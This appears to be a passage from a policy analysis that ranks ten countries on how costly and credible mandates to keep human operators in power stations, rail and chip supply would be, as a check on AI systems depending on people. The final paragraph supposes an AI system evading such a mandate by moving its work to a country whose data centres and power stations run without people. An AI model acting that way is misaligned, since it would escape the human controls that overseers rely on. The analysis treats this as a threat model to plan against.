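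Several countries outside the ten might resemble Italy. In November 2025 the OECD also projected that the population aged 20 to 64 would fall by more than 30% over forty years in Poland, Spain, Greece and the three Baltic states.

### The United States and the other low-cost countries

The United States gets the highest mark for its record because it adopted the two-person train crew rule in 2024 and defended it in court. But regulators are moving to allow reactors without on-site operators, and Texas allows trucks without drivers. The World Justice Project's rule-of-law score for the United States fell by 2.8% between 2024 and 2025, one of the largest drops anywhere.

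The scores also leave out rivalry, which may be the strongest American motive for automating. A president who believed automated factories would give China a military or industrial lead might drop even a mandate that cost very little in wages. Taking two points off the United States for this would put it level with Japan on credibility, while China would stay at zero.

A country can drop human operators in one part of an industry and keep them in another, as Australia has done in rail. Its rail regulator approved driverless iron-ore trains in the remote north-west in 2018. The New South Wales government, however, bought intercity trains that were meant to run without guards at the doors, then paid to modify them after a long union dispute so that guards could keep that job. The trains entered service in 2024. In Britain, some rail companies agreed to keep guards, while others put drivers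 in charge of the doors.

India has a low credibility score, but its mandates would face little demographic pressure. In December 2023 its transport minister, Nitin Gadkari, said he would never allow driverless cars because they would cost drivers their jobs. A rule can survive under weak institutions if it costs little and protects many voters. Experts interviewed by the Economist Intelligence Unit disagreed about how quickly automation would replace cheap labor. Harry Patrinos of the World Bank expected farming economies to escape most automation for a while, whereas Milan Sheth of the consultancy EY thought India's technology companies would adopt AI about as quickly as Western ones.

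India will eventually age too. The OECD projects that by 2084 it will have about 51 people over 65 for every 100 aged 20 to 64, close to Japan's ratio today.

### How far the ranking depends on the choices behind it

Dropping each indicator in turn, then doubling each in turn, gives six alternative versions of the cost score and eight of the credibility score. The table shows the range of places each country took across these versions and the original ranking. First place means the highest cost or the lowest credibility, and tied countries share the place closer to first.

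| | Place for high cost | Place for low credibility |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 1 | 2–3 |
| China | 1–3 | 1 |
| Japan | 1–3 | 2–4 |
| Germany | 3–5 | 4–7 |
| Italy | 3–5 | 4–8 |
| France | 5–6 | 7–10 |
| United Kingdom | 5–7 | 4–8 |
| United States | 5–7 | 4–8 |
| Australia | 5–7 | 7–10 |
| India | 7–10 | 2–4 |

South Korea always has the highest cost score, sometimes tied with China or Japan, and China always has the lowest credibility. No country outside East Asia has a higher cost score than any of these three, although Germany and Italy tie with China if migration is left out. The ranking of Germany, Italy, Britain and the United States on credibility depends heavily on the weights, so it means little.

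The missing vacancy rates may have only a limited effect on the ranking. If vacancies added between zero and two points to each country's score, Japan and China would score at least 5, and Germany and Italy at most 5. The East Asian countries would still rank first as a group or tie for first, but Japan or China could overtake South Korea, and France could fall below the United States.

China's score for readiness to automate is the most doubtful figure. The 2018 index ranked China ninth among these ten countries, but it now installs more than half of the world's new industrial robots. Giving it the full two points would raise its cost score to 6, equal to South Korea's.

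These tests can't correct for an indicator that measures the wrong thing in every country. For example, all ten countries require two pilots on airliners, regardless of their unions or courts, because foreign governments also enforce that rule. The credibility score applies better to power grids and ports, which each government controls alone.

### Other indices

Published indices of automation readiness rank the countries differently because they don't account for the need for workers. Among the ten countries, the Economist Intelligence Unit places Germany second and France fourth, ahead of Italy and China, whose workforces are shrinking faster. The IMF's AI Preparedness Index for 2023, which covers digital infrastructure, skills, innovation and regulation, ranks the United States first among the ten. Both indices are better guides to which countries could automate than to which would have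 the most difficulty if they had to keep human operators.

Employer surveys are a weak guide to which countries lack workers because of demographic decline. In ManpowerGroup's survey for 2025, 80% of Indian employers said they had trouble finding the skills they needed, compared with 77% in Japan. India has hundreds of millions more workers than Japan and a growing workforce, so the answers must mostly reflect skills, pay and employers' expectations. ManpowerGroup also sells recruitment services, which gives it a commercial interest in reporting shortages.

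### Whether the leaders in AI matter more than the oldest countries

An AI system that needs no people is most likely to appear where the leading models and data centres are, so South Korea's birth rate may not matter much. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in 2025 that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in the AI supercomputers it could identify, and China about 15%. Weighting the two countries' cost scores by those shares gives an average of about 1.7, compared with 2.7 for all ten countries counted equally. Demography would put little pressure on a mandate that covered American data centres and the power stations that supply them.

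This objection is mostly right about electricity. If the United States kept operators in its power stations, Japan's shortage of train drivers would barely affect whether American AI systems depended on people. The American government could hardly blame a shrinking workforce if it refused to adopt such a mandate.

This argument is less convincing for chips. South Korean companies make most of the high-bandwidth memory that AI processors need, and Japanese companies supply much of the silicon and many of the chemicals for chip factories. Taiwan, which makes most advanced AI chips, has one of the lowest birth rates in the world. As long as AI systems can't replace these suppliers, people in ageing countries control some of the most important chokepoints. A mandate to keep people in these jobs would cover far more workers than one for control rooms, and the countries paying for it would be among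 those losing workers fastest.

If only one country can make a chip, its workers have power over AI systems everywhere. But an AI system could get around a mandate covering electricity by moving its work to a country that lets data centres and power stations run without people. For electricity, the least credible mandate among countries with large data centres therefore matters more than the average one, and on these scores that would be China's.
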